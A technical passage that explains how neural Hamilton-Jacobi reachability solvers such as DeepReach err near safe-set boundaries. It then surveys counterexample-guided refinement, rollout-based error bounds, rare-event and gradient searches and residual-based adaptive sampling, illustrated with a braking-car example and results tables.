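# Counterexample-guided refinement and adaptive sampling for neural reachability solvers

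## What a neural reachability solver learns, and what counts as an error

Reachability analysis is a part of control theory that studies which states a system can reach. Engineers concerned with safety use it to find the states from which a controller can keep a car, an aircraft or a robot safe, even under the worst-case effects of wind, another vehicle or a flaw in the model. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability turns this into a partial differential equation. The solution is a function of the system's state that is positive where the controller can guarantee safety and negative where it cannot.

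Traditional solvers compute this function on a grid of states, which becomes too large once the state has more than about six variables. A neural reachability solver instead trains a neural network to satisfy the equation. This works for larger systems, but the network only approximates the solution, and near the border between safe and unsafe states a small error can give an unsafe state a positive value. Two groups of methods aim to correct such errors. Counterexample-guided refinement searches for states where the trained network is wrong and retrains it on them. Adaptive sampling moves the training points towards regions where errors are likely or serious. Both require a definition of an error, and researchers use at least three that are not equivalent.

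### The value function and its equation

The system's state x might include positions, angles and speeds. It changes according to dx/dt = f(x, u, d), where u is an input chosen by a controller and d is a disturbance that acts at the same time. Both u and d have fixed limits. The failure set contains the states that count as failures, such as those in which two aircraft are closer than the minimum permitted distance. A margin function l(x), usually the signed distance to the failure set, is positive outside that set and negative inside it.

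The value function V(x, t) is the smallest safety margin the system reaches between time t and a final time T, under the best control and the worst disturbance. The states with V above 0 make up the safe set. All other states belong to the backward reachable tube, from which the worst disturbance leads to failure before T whatever the controller does.

A simple example is a car driving straight at a wall with no disturbance. The car is p metres from the wall, moves towards it at v metres per second, and can brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. The margin is p. Under full braking, the car stops in v seconds and travels v²/2 metres, so if the time horizon is long enough for it to stop, the smallest future margin is V = p − v²/2. The car is safe when V is positive.

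For most systems nobody can write V down like this, and one has to solve for it. The equation is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V), l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x),

where H(x, ∇V) = max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(x, u, d).

The product ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes because the state moves. The first term in the braces is therefore the total rate of change of V along a trajectory with best control and worst disturbance. The second term is the present margin minus the worst margin from now on, and it cannot be negative because that minimum includes the present moment. The smaller of the two terms must be zero, so at any state and time either the worst moment still lies ahead and V stays constant on the way there, or the worst moment is now and V equals l. The condition at time T sets V to the current margin because no time is left.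 V also provides a controller, because the u that attains the maximum in H is the safest action.

For many systems, V stops changing as the horizon grows, and the time derivative drops out of the equation. The car's value function converges once the remaining time exceeds v, the time the car needs to stop. With a shorter time τ remaining, V is p − vτ + τ²/2.

The value function often has kinks, where its gradient does not exist. Many different functions can satisfy the equation everywhere except at their kinks. The correct one, called the viscosity solution, also satisfies an extra condition at those points.

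### From grids to DeepReach

A grid solver stores V at every node and steps the equation backwards from T. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use a grid of 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 nodes, about 159 million, for a car model with five state variables. The number of nodes grows exponentially with the number of variables, and a finer grid also requires smaller time steps. They put the practical limit at six variables on standard hardware. Three vehicles, each with two coordinates and a heading, have nine variables between them, so a grid with 100 nodes per variable would need 10¹⁸ nodes.

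*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) replaced the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns a value. Most later neural solvers of this kind build on it. The network has three hidden layers of 512 units with sine activations, because the equation contains gradients and sine activations represent these much better than the usual piecewise linear units do. Training examples have correct values only at the final time, so the training signal comes from the equation itself. The learned function is inserted into the left-hand side of the variational inequality at chosen states and times, called collocation points. The result should be zero. Any difference from zero is the residual, and training reduces its absolute value. A second loss term penalises the difference from l at time T. Without it, the network could learn a useless solution, since any constant that lies below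 l everywhere also satisfies the inequality.

For the first 10,000 iterations, the network trains only at the final time T. Over another 100,000 iterations, a curriculum lowers the earliest permitted time linearly from T to 0, so the network fits short horizons before long ones. In the car example, it would first fit p, then the slightly lower values for a short remaining time, and finally p − v²/2. The order matters because values at long horizons depend on values at short ones, so errors at short horizons affect the values at long ones.

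At each iteration, Bansal and Tomlin draw 65,000 states uniformly at random. In three dimensions, that is as dense as a grid with 40 nodes per axis. In nine dimensions, it is equivalent to between three and four nodes per axis, and all 6.5 billion points from the 100,000 iterations are equivalent to about twelve. A network can interpolate smoothly between sparse points, but very few of them fall on a narrow feature of the value function. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes DeepReach as data-inefficient for this reason, since accurate boundaries of reachable sets become harder to learn as systems grow more complex.

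The results are good on average, but the errors are not spread evenly. The standard test is Air3D, a pursuit game between two aircraft in relative coordinates, for which a nearly exact solution exists. After 16 hours of training, DeepReach misclassified 0.43% of the volume in Air3D. Hofgard (2024), in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, examined the pretrained Air3D model and found that the approximation was visibly worse at the relative heading where the aircraft face each other.

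Errors matter most when they change the sign of the value. A false-safe state is an unsafe state with a positive learned value, and a false-unsafe state is a safe state with a negative one. (Papers call false-safe states false positives or false negatives, depending on whether the test is for safety or for danger.) The learned value is usually used in a safety filter, which lets an ordinary controller run until the value falls to zero and then takes over. False-safe states can make the filter take over too late, while false-unsafe states make it intervene needlessly, which reduces performance but, as Wang and colleagues stress, not safety.

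How the errors divide between the two kinds is largely a matter of chance. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, trained a later variant of DeepReach on Air3D and on the same game in six absolute coordinates. The trained network gave positive values to 0.22% of the unsafe states in three dimensions and 1.23% in six. Its value was above the true value at about a third of all states in three dimensions and just over half in six. Errors also vary between training runs. Wang and colleagues report a run on a seven-variable racing car that developed large errors late in the curriculum. The filter from that run kept the car safe in 94% of trials, compared with 100% for every other run with the same settings. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, accordingly call the set of states with positive learned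 value only a "candidate safe set".

### A braking car with a slightly wrong value function

Suppose training on the braking car produces W = p − 0.4v² instead of the true value function V = p − 0.5v². At p = 0.45 and v = 1, the learned value is +0.05, so the car appears to have five centimetres to spare. It actually needs half a metre to stop, so even full braking would carry it to p = −0.05, five centimetres past the face of the wall. The true value is therefore −0.05, and the state is false-safe.

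The residual of W takes two lines to compute. The gradient of W is 1 in the direction of p and −0.8v in the direction of v, while p changes at the rate −v and v at the rate −u. Full braking, u = 1, maximises the product, so H = −v + 0.8v = −0.2v. The other term, l − W = 0.4v², is never negative, so the residual is −0.2v. (For the true function the same calculation gives −v + v = 0.)

Following the car as it brakes shows what this residual does:

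| Time (s) | Speed v | Distance p | True value | Learned value | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.45 | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.14 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

The true value stays constant, as the equation requires, but the learned value falls, and its rate of change is the residual. After s seconds the speed is 1 − s, so the residual is −0.2(1 − s), and its integral from 0 to 1 is −0.1. The learned function is exact at rest, because there W = p, so the error of 0.1 at the start is the sum of all the residuals on the way to the stop.

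*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) proves the general version for systems without disturbance. Suppose a learned function never exceeds the margin l but exceeds the true value by b at some state. Then the negative residuals along the trajectory that its own controller produces add up to at least b in magnitude. The result does not determine where on the trajectory these residuals occur.

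The residuals that cause an error can be far from the state where the error appears. A second learned function equals p − 0.4v² at speeds up to 0.5 and p − 0.5v² + 0.025 at higher speeds, and the two pieces meet at v = 0.5. Above that speed the residual is exactly zero, yet the learned value is too high by 0.025 everywhere. The state p = 0.49, v = 1 has a learned value of +0.015 but a true value of −0.01. This error comes entirely from the last half second of braking, when the car's speed is at most 0.5. More collocation points around the false-safe state would change nothing because the loss there is already zero, so the points have to go at low speeds.

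### Three kinds of counterexample

A counterexample is a state where the learned value function violates a stated condition. Three conditions are common, and the value function learned for the braking car violates all of them, though not at the same states.

The most direct condition requires the residual to stay below a fixed bound in absolute value. A collocation point with a larger residual proves that the learned function does not solve the equation there. Some methods concentrate training on the points where the residual is largest. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025), which writes the equation in a slightly different form, shows how a bound on the residual limits the error in the learned value. If the residual is at most ε₂ at every state and time, and the error at time T is at most ε₁, then the learned value at any time t differs from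 the true value by at most ε₁ + ε₂(T − t). For the braking car at v = 1, the same reasoning bounds the error by 0.2, the largest residual times one second. The actual error is half that because the residual shrinks as the car slows.

The equation must hold at every point, but Solanki and colleagues point out that a network with a low average loss can still have regions where the loss is high. Hofgard's convergence theorem says that the learned function approaches the true one if the largest residual goes to zero, assuming that the true one is smooth, and he warns that a shrinking average may not be enough. Kinks make this worse. Jang and Xiao show that, without a disturbance, a function can satisfy the equation at almost every point, match l at time T, and still lie above the true value. The violations are then all at kinks, which a random point hits with probability zero. A network with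 sine activations has thin bands where its gradient changes quickly instead of true kinks, and uniform sampling puts few points in them.

A single large residual is weak evidence of an error at the state where it occurs. At p = 0.9 and v = 1 the residual of W is −0.2, the same as at the false-safe state, but the car is safe according to both the learned value of 0.5 and the true value of 0.4. The sign of the residual is somewhat informative, because negative residuals push the learned value up, towards false-safe errors, and positive ones push it down. (Givens and colleagues define the residual with the opposite sign.) DeepReach's loss uses the absolute value of the residual, so it ignores the sign.

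A rollout tests the consequence directly by simulating the system under the learned controller from a state with a positive learned value and checking whether it enters the failure set. From p = 0.45 and v = 1, the car reaches the wall after 0.68 seconds. Since full braking is known to be optimal here, this one simulation proves that the state is unsafe. Usually the optimal controller is unknown, and a failed rollout shows only that the learned controller fails from that state, though a better one might succeed. Lin and Bansal (2022), who build a verification method on rollouts in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, say only that one cannot ensure the safety of such a state.

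Experiments by Givens and colleagues show that this happens in practice. They simulated the pursuit game from states that the exact solution had confirmed as safe, with the DeepReach variant as a safety filter and a pursuer that always turned towards the evader. The aircraft collided in 4.6% of the runs in three dimensions and in 3.4% in six. A refinement method that labelled the starting states of those collisions unsafe and retrained on the labels would teach the network false-unsafe states.

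When there is no disturbance, a successful rollout is better evidence than a failed one. Safety requires only that some control work, and the rollout shows one that does, so the state is safe for the simulated horizon, up to simulation error. With a disturbance, this advantage disappears because the simulation uses only one disturbance policy, and a state that survives it may still fail under a worse one.

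The last condition applies to the learned safe set as a whole. From every state inside it, some control should keep the system inside for the next step. A state from which no control does so is a one-step exit. For example, the learned value is +0.01 at p = 0.41 and v = 1, but after a tenth of a second of full braking the car is at p = 0.315 and v = 0.9, where the value is −0.009. In continuous time, only the boundary needs to be checked. Wang and colleagues give the criterion, which goes back to a theorem of Nagumo, for a smooth function whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary. The system can remain in the set if and only if at each boundary point some control keeps the value from falling. W fails this at every boundary point with positive speed. Yet the false-safe state at p = 0.45 passes the one-step test, with a value of 0.031 after the same tenth of a second, and its trajectory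 leaves the learned set only after 0.29 seconds.

An exit proves that a controller cannot hold the system inside the learned safe set, but not that the state is unsafe, because the true safe set may extend further. Suppose the car never exceeds 1 metre per second and the learned function is p − 0.5. Every state with a positive value is truly safe, since half a metre is always enough to stop, so there are no false-safe states. But a car at p = 0.5 and v = 0.8 leaves the learned set at once, however hard it brakes, and stops 18 centimetres from the wall. The residual at that state is −0.8, four times the largest in magnitude in the table above.

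Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, name two properties that approximation errors can destroy: the learned set must contain no failure states, and the system must be able to remain in the set, which means the set has no exits. If both hold at every state, then every state in the set is safe for all time, however inaccurate the values inside may be. Random testing cannot prove that they hold everywhere, so some methods use a verifier, a solver that either returns a counterexample or proves that none exists. Conversely, if the learned set contains a false-safe state, there must be an exit or a failure state somewhere in the set, though possibly far from that state.

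This form of the test suits a converged value function. With a finite horizon, a trajectory that must stay safe for ten seconds needs to stay safe for only nine more after the first second, and the true nine-second safe set is at least as large as the ten-second one. A trajectory can therefore leave the ten-second set even when the value function is correct, so the test has to compare each new state with the learned safe set for the remaining time.

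## Searching for states the network misjudges

The simplest way to look for false-safe states is to pick states at random from the learned safe set, simulate the learned controller from each, and see which runs fail. If a fraction q of the states fail, n independent rollouts all miss them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. This probability drops to 5% when n is about 3/q, because ln 20 ≈ 3. Finding one failure with 95% probability therefore takes about 300 rollouts if one state in a hundred fails, and about 3 million if one in a million does. A refinement loop needs many failures to retrain on, and each additional one takes another 1/q rollouts on average.

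Better training makes false-safe states rarer and so harder to find. In the braking car example, with distances up to 1 metre and speeds up to 1 metre per second, the learned function p − 0.4v² makes one state in 30 false-safe, so 90 rollouts will probably find one. If longer training moved the coefficient from 0.4 to 0.4999, only one state in 30,000 would be false-safe, and it would take 90,000 rollouts to have the same chance of finding one. Adding state variables also makes the search harder, and Yang and colleagues describe counterexamples in high-dimensional systems as extremely sparse.

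A search that finds nothing still puts a limit on the error rate. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, give the general rule for systems without a disturbance. If k of N rollouts fail, the true failure rate is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β, for any ε that satisfies

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

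The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true rate were ε. With k = 0 it reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is the 3/q rule applied in reverse. After 3 million rollouts without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. Lin and Bansal require much higher confidence, setting β to 10⁻¹⁶, but this raises the number of rollouts only from 3/ε to about 37/ε.

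They tried the rule on three cars that must avoid one another, a system with nine state variables. If none of their 3,684,118 rollouts fails, that is enough to bound the failure rate below one in 100,000. The largest learned set that passed without a failure covered 56% of the state space. Accepting some failures raised the bound to 26 in 100,000 but extended the set to 81%. Requiring zero failures had excluded a large region where failures were very rare, because of a few bad states.

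### The worst false-safe value

A search also needs some way to rank what it finds. A failed rollout from a state with a learned value of 0.001 may only mean that the boundary is slightly off, while one from a state with a value of 0.3 points to a serious error. In their earlier paper, Lin and Bansal define the worst false-safe value, δ, as the highest learned value of any state whose rollout fails:

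δ = max { learned value of x : the rollout from x enters the failure set }.

If δ were known exactly, every state with a learned value above δ would be safe, so raising the threshold from 0 to δ would correct the learned safe set. For the braking car with learned value p − 0.4v², the worst case is p = 0.5 at v = 1, where the learned value is 0.1 and the car just touches the wall. Raising the threshold to 0.1 removes every false-safe state, but it also removes safe states, such as a car standing still 9 centimetres from the wall. In total, the correction removes 8% of the truly safe states because it applies the high-speed error at every speed.

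Lin and Bansal estimate δ by repeated random sampling. They draw N states, simulate each, and set the threshold to the highest learned value among the failures. They then draw N new states from above that threshold and repeat until a whole round passes without a failure, which usually takes three or four rounds. Rejecting a state below the threshold takes one evaluation of the network and no simulation. With N = 75,683, their theorem bounds the failure rate above the final threshold at one in a thousand, with the same confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁶.

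One test used a deliberately undertrained network. DeepReach was trained for 8,000 epochs instead of the usual 100,000 on a problem in which a car must steer around a circular obstacle with a radius of 25 centimetres. The search returned δ = 0.37, so a state with a supposed margin of 37 centimetres led to a collision. With full training, δ was −0.0016. The negative value means that the search found no failures inside the learned safe set, and the threshold could be lowered slightly. On the three-car problem, the correction removed 26% of the learned safe set.

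These estimates of δ are still too low. Lin and Bansal drew a million new states above each final threshold and found 3 failures for the undertrained network, 32 for the fully trained one and 5 for the three cars. The theorem allows this, since all three failure rates are far below one in a thousand. The 3/q rule also predicts it. At a failure rate of three in a million, a round of 75,683 rollouts has only about a one in five chance of hitting a failure.

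Most of the undertrained network's errors were at headings close to π. To use such patterns, Lin and Bansal trained a second small network on a million rollouts to predict how badly each state would fail. They sorted the states into ten groups by this prediction and estimated δ separately for each group. The corrected safe set grew by 35%, because the errors near π no longer raised the threshold elsewhere. The predictor only had to be accurate enough to separate regions with large errors from the rest.

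### Rare-event search

Engineers who estimate the risk of aircraft collisions or system failures have long faced the same problem of events too rare for plain simulation. Unlike plain random sampling, their methods use near misses, such as a rollout that passes 2 centimetres from the failure set without entering it, to help decide where to look next.

The cross-entropy method adjusts the distribution that starting states are sampled from. A search might begin with a broad Gaussian, simulate trajectories from 1,000 starting states, and rank the states by the smallest margin along each trajectory. It then fits a new Gaussian to the worst 100 and samples from that. After several rounds, most samples lie close to failures. Estimating how common failures are requires weighting each sample by the ratio of its probability under the original distribution to that under the new one. A search that only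 needs examples for retraining can skip the weights.

Importance splitting keeps the original distribution and breaks the rare event into steps. In the basic version, which *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* describes, nested sets surround the event, and the simulation makes extra copies of a trajectory when it first enters the next set. If a failure has a probability of one in a million, it might be split into six steps that each have a one in ten chance of success, and a thousand trajectories at each step would give a usable estimate. The sets are usually levels of an importance function, which scores how close a trajectory has come to the event. If the event is throwing several heads in a row, *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) suggests using the number of heads so far as the importance function.

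Copying a trajectory helps only if the copies can then diverge. A rollout in neural reachability is usually deterministic once the starting state and both policies are fixed, so all copies would end in the same state. Subset simulation, a variant of this method, avoids the problem because it can copy the starting states and perturb them slightly.

Work on neural reachability seems to have made little use of these methods. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) comes closest. It combines importance sampling with adaptive exploration to find failures that ordinary sampling would rarely reach, and it bounds the failure probability of a proposed set of safe starting states, which could be a learned set. *Multi-Level Multi-Fidelity Methods for Path Integral and Safe Control* (2025) applies subset simulation to a stochastic system with five variables,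 using nested safe sets, but only as a baseline. Methods that combined coarse and fine simulations had smaller errors. Neither the system nor the safe sets involved a learned value function.

These methods may give mixed results on learned functions because they depend on a score that improves steadily on the way to a failure. The fault-tree paper calls finding a good one highly non-trivial. The smallest margin along a rollout is an obvious choice for broad errors such as the braking car's, but if the network is wrong only in a small isolated region, nearby rollouts show no sign of the error. A poor choice can also do harm. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) points out that importance sampling based on a standard heuristic can perform much worse than plain simulation.

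A narrow search may also miss whole regions. For the car with p − 0.4v², the deepest failures inside the learned safe set are at the highest speed, so a single Gaussian would concentrate there and miss the false-safe states at lower speeds. That is acceptable for estimating δ, but a refinement loop needs examples from every region with errors.

### What a failed rollout proves

All of these searches use rollouts to decide which states are wrong. Without a disturbance, every truly unsafe state fails its rollout, but so do safe states that the learned controller mishandles. Lin and Bansal's δ counts both kinds, so it is at least as high as the highest learned value of a truly unsafe state. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) uses a stricter definition, counting a state as an error of this type only if its learned value is safe and it lies outside the viability kernel, the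 set of states from which some controller can keep the system safe.

The appropriate definition depends on the purpose. If the learned controller will drive the car, it makes sense to exclude any state from which that controller crashes, even if the state itself is safe. Labels for retraining the value function need the stricter definition.

Rollouts can also uncover false-unsafe states. One example in Lin and Bansal's 2023 paper is a rocket that must reach a landing zone, so the safe states are those from which it can land. Lin and Bansal compared learned values with simulated outcomes and recovered a safe set 9.6% larger at the same level of assurance. Much of the gain came from states whose trajectories leave the region the network was trained on. The learned values outside that region were unreliable, but their relative order was still good enough for the learned controller to land the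 rocket.

In a game, the result also depends on the opponent, and *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) measured how much. The researchers trained several pairs of policies for a pursuit between two wheeled robots, with six state variables in total, and computed a nearly exact solution on a grid. They then chose 100 starting states that were safe according to the grid solution but close to the boundary, with true values between 0 and 0.1. A perfect evader would escape from all of them. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each evader was caught. ISAACS is a reinforcement-learning method that trains a controller and an adversary together, and MADR is the researchers' own extension of DeepReach.

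| Evader | DeepReach pursuer | ISAACS pursuer | MADR pursuer | MADR pursuer that follows | Grid pursuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 45 | 63 | 58 | 70 | 71 |
| ISAACS | 20 | 32 | 55 | 56 | 60 |
| MADR | 1 | 7 | 17 | 13 | 17 |
| Grid | 0 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The pursuer from the same network catches the DeepReach evader 45 times, while the grid pursuer catches it 71 times. Testing against only the first pursuer would therefore miss failures from at least 26 starting states. The gap is larger for ISAACS, which loses 20 runs to the DeepReach pursuer and 60 to the grid pursuer. The DeepReach pursuer catches the MADR evader only once, but the grid pursuer catches it 17 times.

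Testing the evader against a pursuer derived from the same learned function is especially unreliable. Both policies follow that function's gradient, so where the gradient is wrong, the pursuer may fail to exploit the evader's mistake.

All 100 starting states are safe, so these captures show only that the evaders play badly. Even the grid evader loses 10 runs to the grid pursuer, probably because of errors from the grid and the time steps, so we should expect any policy to fail a few times this close to the boundary. If a starting state were unsafe, a weak pursuer would let the evader escape, which would hide a false-safe error.

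A pursuer can be weak even with a good value function. The optimal strategy assumes that the evader will play perfectly. Under that assumption, the pursuer cannot win when the evader is in a safe state, so the value function gives it little guidance. It may drift too far away to benefit when a real evader makes an error. Teoh and colleagues added a rule that keeps the pursuer close to the evader when the choice of action barely affects the value. This raised captures of the DeepReach evader from 58 to 70, almost as many as the grid pursuer made, but reduced captures of their own evader from 17 to 13.

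A more direct remedy is to hold the controller fixed and search for a disturbance that makes it fail. Teoh and colleagues do this while generating training data, trying 100 disturbance sequences in each of ten rounds and keeping the most damaging. Both of Lin and Bansal's papers leave worst-case disturbances to future work, so their error bounds do not cover games against such disturbances.

### Following the gradient inside the learned safe set

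Random and rare-event searches need only the outcomes of simulations, but a neural network also provides gradients, which show how to change a state to make a violation worse. Yang and colleagues use these gradients to look for two kinds of counterexample in discrete-time systems with a fixed controller. The first search looks for failure states inside the learned safe set by minimizing the margin l(x). The second looks for states that leave the set in one step by minimizing the learned value at F(x), the state one step after x. Both searches require the learned value at x itself to be at least zero. Any negative result is a counterexample, so neither search has to reach the minimum.

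The basic method is projected gradient ascent with backtracking. Each search starts from a random state in the learned safe set and steps in the direction in which the violation grows fastest. If the step leaves the permitted range of states, the search moves back to the nearest permitted one. If the new state is outside the learned safe set, the search tries again with a shorter step, up to 20 times. Yang and colleagues run 1,000 searches in parallel, each ten steps long.

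The search stalls near the boundary of the learned safe set. One time step changes the state only a little, so the learned value at F(x) has almost the same gradient as the learned value at x. The direction that makes an exit worse therefore points almost straight out of the set. Near the boundary, nearly every search step in that direction ends outside the set, so the method shortens its steps until it stops moving. Exits do lie close to the boundary, but often at a different place along it, which the search cannot reach because it can only move towards the boundary.

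The braking car illustrates this with a new learned function, p − 0.6v² + 0.1v, for speeds between 0.2 and 1. The function is too high by 0.1v(1 − v), so there are false-safe states at every speed below 1. A tenth of a second of full braking changes the learned value by 0.02v − 0.011, which is negative only below 0.55 metres per second. All one-step exits are therefore below that speed, in a strip along the boundary that contains about one state in 650. A search that starts at p = 0.6 and v = 0.8 with steps of length 0.1 reaches p = 0.45 and v = 0.93 after two steps. The next full step would leave the learned safe set, so backtracking shortens it. By following the gradient, the search has moved away from the exits, and it stops on the boundary at a speed of about 0.94, where there are none.

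Yang and colleagues' alternative, boundary-guided backtracking, turns the step as well as shortening it. Let g be the unit vector along which the violation grows fastest, and n the unit vector along which the learned value at x falls fastest, so that n points straight out of the learned safe set. The method computes a sideways direction

b = (g · n) g − n, rescaled to length 1,

and then tries

x_new = Π[ x + 0.8ˢ ( 0.5ˢ g + (1 − 0.5ˢ) b ) ]

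for s = 0, 1, 2 and so on, until x_new lies in the learned safe set. Lengths here are in units of the basic step, and Π moves the state back into the permitted range if necessary. (The numbers 0.8 and 0.5 are the settings from Yang and colleagues' experiments.)

At s = 0 the step follows g at full length, as in the basic method. Each failed attempt shortens the step by a fifth and halves the share of g, so the direction turns towards b. Since b is perpendicular to g and points partly back into the learned safe set, the combined step eventually runs along the boundary. The step always keeps some component along g, so a short enough step still increases the violation.

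Suppose g and n are one degree apart and the boundary is flat. After six failed attempts, the step no longer points outwards and is still about a quarter of its full length. The basic method would have to keep shrinking its step because the step's direction never changes. If g and n were exactly parallel, b would be zero, leaving no sideways direction to follow.

In the car example, the two directions are about 0.6 degrees apart near the point where the basic search stops. Starting from p = 0.45 and v = 0.93, boundary-guided backtracking moves along the boundary towards lower speeds and reaches v = 0.83 after four steps. It then continues towards the exits below 0.55. Ten steps in total would be too few to reach them from this start, but some of 1,000 random starts will be much closer.

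### Projecting onto the boundary at every step

*Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, Liu and Dolan, 2022) presents an older method, developed for control barrier functions, that keeps the search on the boundary. These functions also mark a safe set by their sign, and they require that some control can keep the system from crossing the set's boundary. The search starts from states on the boundary, and each step removes the part of the gradient that points off the boundary and moves along what remains. Because the boundary is curved, the new state is slightly off it, so a second round of gradient descent returns the state to the boundary by reducing the absolute value of the learned function to zero.

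Liu and colleagues take 20 such steps with 500 states at a time. Half of the states come from the previous search, and half are new random points on the boundary. Training with a single counterexample at a time did not finish, while batches of 50 or 100 took under two hours. Batches of 500 took 11 hours, mainly because sampling so many points on the boundary is slow.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on a quadcopter balancing a pendulum, a system with ten state variables. After training, 99% of randomly chosen boundary states met the condition. The average violation was 1.75, but when they reran the same search with more samples and computing time, it found one of 15.19. Training with shorter searches had not removed the most serious error.

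Liu and colleagues work in continuous time, where a trajectory can leave the safe set only through its boundary. In discrete time, a state slightly inside the boundary can also jump out of the set. Yang and colleagues argue that in discrete time the search needs to be close to the boundary only at the end, and that returning to it at every step wastes effort.

The comparison of the three methods covered nine control tasks. Each iteration searches for counterexamples and updates the network. Iterations are counted until a verifier confirms that no counterexamples remain, up to a limit of 100,000.

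| Task | State variables | Projection at every step | Basic backtracking | Boundary-guided backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Integrator | 2 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 1,500 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Unicycle | 3 | limit reached | 54,100 | 6,900 |
| Lane Keep | 4 | 41,000 | 33,100 | 5,900 |
| Quadrotor | 4 | 21,800 | 3,100 | 1,600 |
| Cart Pole | 4 | 43,800 | 62,600 | 2,400 |
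| Point Mass | 4 | limit reached | 35,100 | 8,600 |
| Robot Dog | 5 | limit reached | 51,500 | 6,300 |
| Robot Arm | 6 | limit reached | limit reached | 25,200 |

The choice of method hardly matters with two state variables, but with three or more, boundary-guided backtracking needs fewer iterations than the other methods on every task. It is also the only method that finishes the robot arm task. On Cart Pole, where a moving cart balances a pole, it took 83 seconds, compared with 1,277 for projection and 4,590 for basic backtracking.

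On Cart Pole, an iteration with projection took about 29 milliseconds, slightly less than the boundary-guided method's 35, but the projection method was slower overall because it needed about 18 times as many iterations. Basic backtracking was worse in both respects. Each iteration took 73 milliseconds, perhaps because a search stuck at the boundary uses up all its attempts to shorten the step.

Yang and colleagues give one result per task, and results can vary widely between runs. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) repeated the robot arm task three times with gradient search in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, and the time averaged 7,955 seconds with a standard deviation of 10,340. The difference on Quadrotor, 1,600 iterations against 3,100, could therefore be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for a factor of 18 or 26 on Cart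 Pole, or for the same method being ahead on all seven of the larger tasks.

### When the search comes back empty

Even the best of these gradient searches can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none remain. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the verifier runs only after the search has found nothing for a while. On the robot arm, the verifier ran 15 times and confirmed the result only on the last run, so the search had missed remaining counterexamples 14 times. It missed them three times each on Lane Keep and Point Mass.

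Clement and colleagues attribute this to gradient search exploring only near its starting points. They replace it with a method that looks for whole regions of counterexamples. It samples states across the state space and labels each as a violation if it is a failure state inside the learned safe set or a one-step exit. Decision trees trained on these labels divide the space into boxes. The boxes that the trees consistently classify as violating should, with high probability, together cover a chosen share of all violations, such as 95% by volume. The method draws new training examples from these boxes and checks each one exactly before using it.

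On the robot arm, the new method's final verified set contained 70% of the truly safe states, compared with 49% for gradient search. Truly safe means safe under the fixed controller for 100 simulated steps. On a small racing car that has to avoid obstacles, the new method took about 29 minutes, while gradient search did not finish within 150. On Cart Pole the new method was faster, but its safe set was no larger, at 45% compared with 46%. Clement and colleagues explain that the violations there have curved edges, which boxes fit poorly.

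They also tried uniform sampling as the source of counterexamples, with everything else unchanged. For the pendulum, which has two state variables, it needed 1,934 iterations, compared with 1,563 for the boxes. For the robot arm, which has six, it had not succeeded after 5,000 iterations, while the boxes needed 2,129. The 3/q rule still partly applies to the boxes, because the trees learn from sampled states. If a pocket of violations is so small that no sample lands in it, the labels don't include it and the trees can't learn to draw a box around it.

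## Sampling where the equation is violated most

The searches in the previous section assess a state by where its trajectory leads. The residual takes less computation to check, because it depends only on the network's value and derivatives at one state and time, and training computes it anyway. Many methods therefore use the residual to choose the next collocation points. Most of these methods come from research on physics-informed neural networks, which, like DeepReach, learn by reducing the residual of a differential equation. Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from equations in physics, and a direct test on reachability problems was less favourable.

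### Adding points or redrawing them

Residual-based adaptive refinement keeps its existing points and adds new ones. In the version *R-PINN* (2025) describes, the network trains for a while on a background set of points. The method then draws a pool of candidates, computes the residual at each, and adds the m candidates with the largest residuals to the training set. The network trains again, and the cycle repeats. *An Imbalanced Learning-based Sampling Method for Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2025) traces the idea to adaptive mesh refinement, in which engineers subdivide a simulation grid where its errors are largest.

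Suppose a pool contains four candidate points whose residuals have magnitudes 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. With m = 1, refinement adds only the last point. *Energy Dissipation Rate Guided Adaptive Sampling for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) shows the drawback on an equation that models separating materials, where some regions have large errors but only moderate residuals, so refinement gives them no new points.

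The residual-based adaptive distribution (RAD), which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2023, redraws the whole set at intervals from the density

p(x) ∝ |r(x)|ᵏ / mean(|r|ᵏ) + c,

where r is the residual and the mean is over the whole domain. A larger k concentrates the points where the residual is large, and a larger c spreads them out. *Adaptive Domain Decomposition for Finite Basis Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) still uses the original default, k = c = 1.

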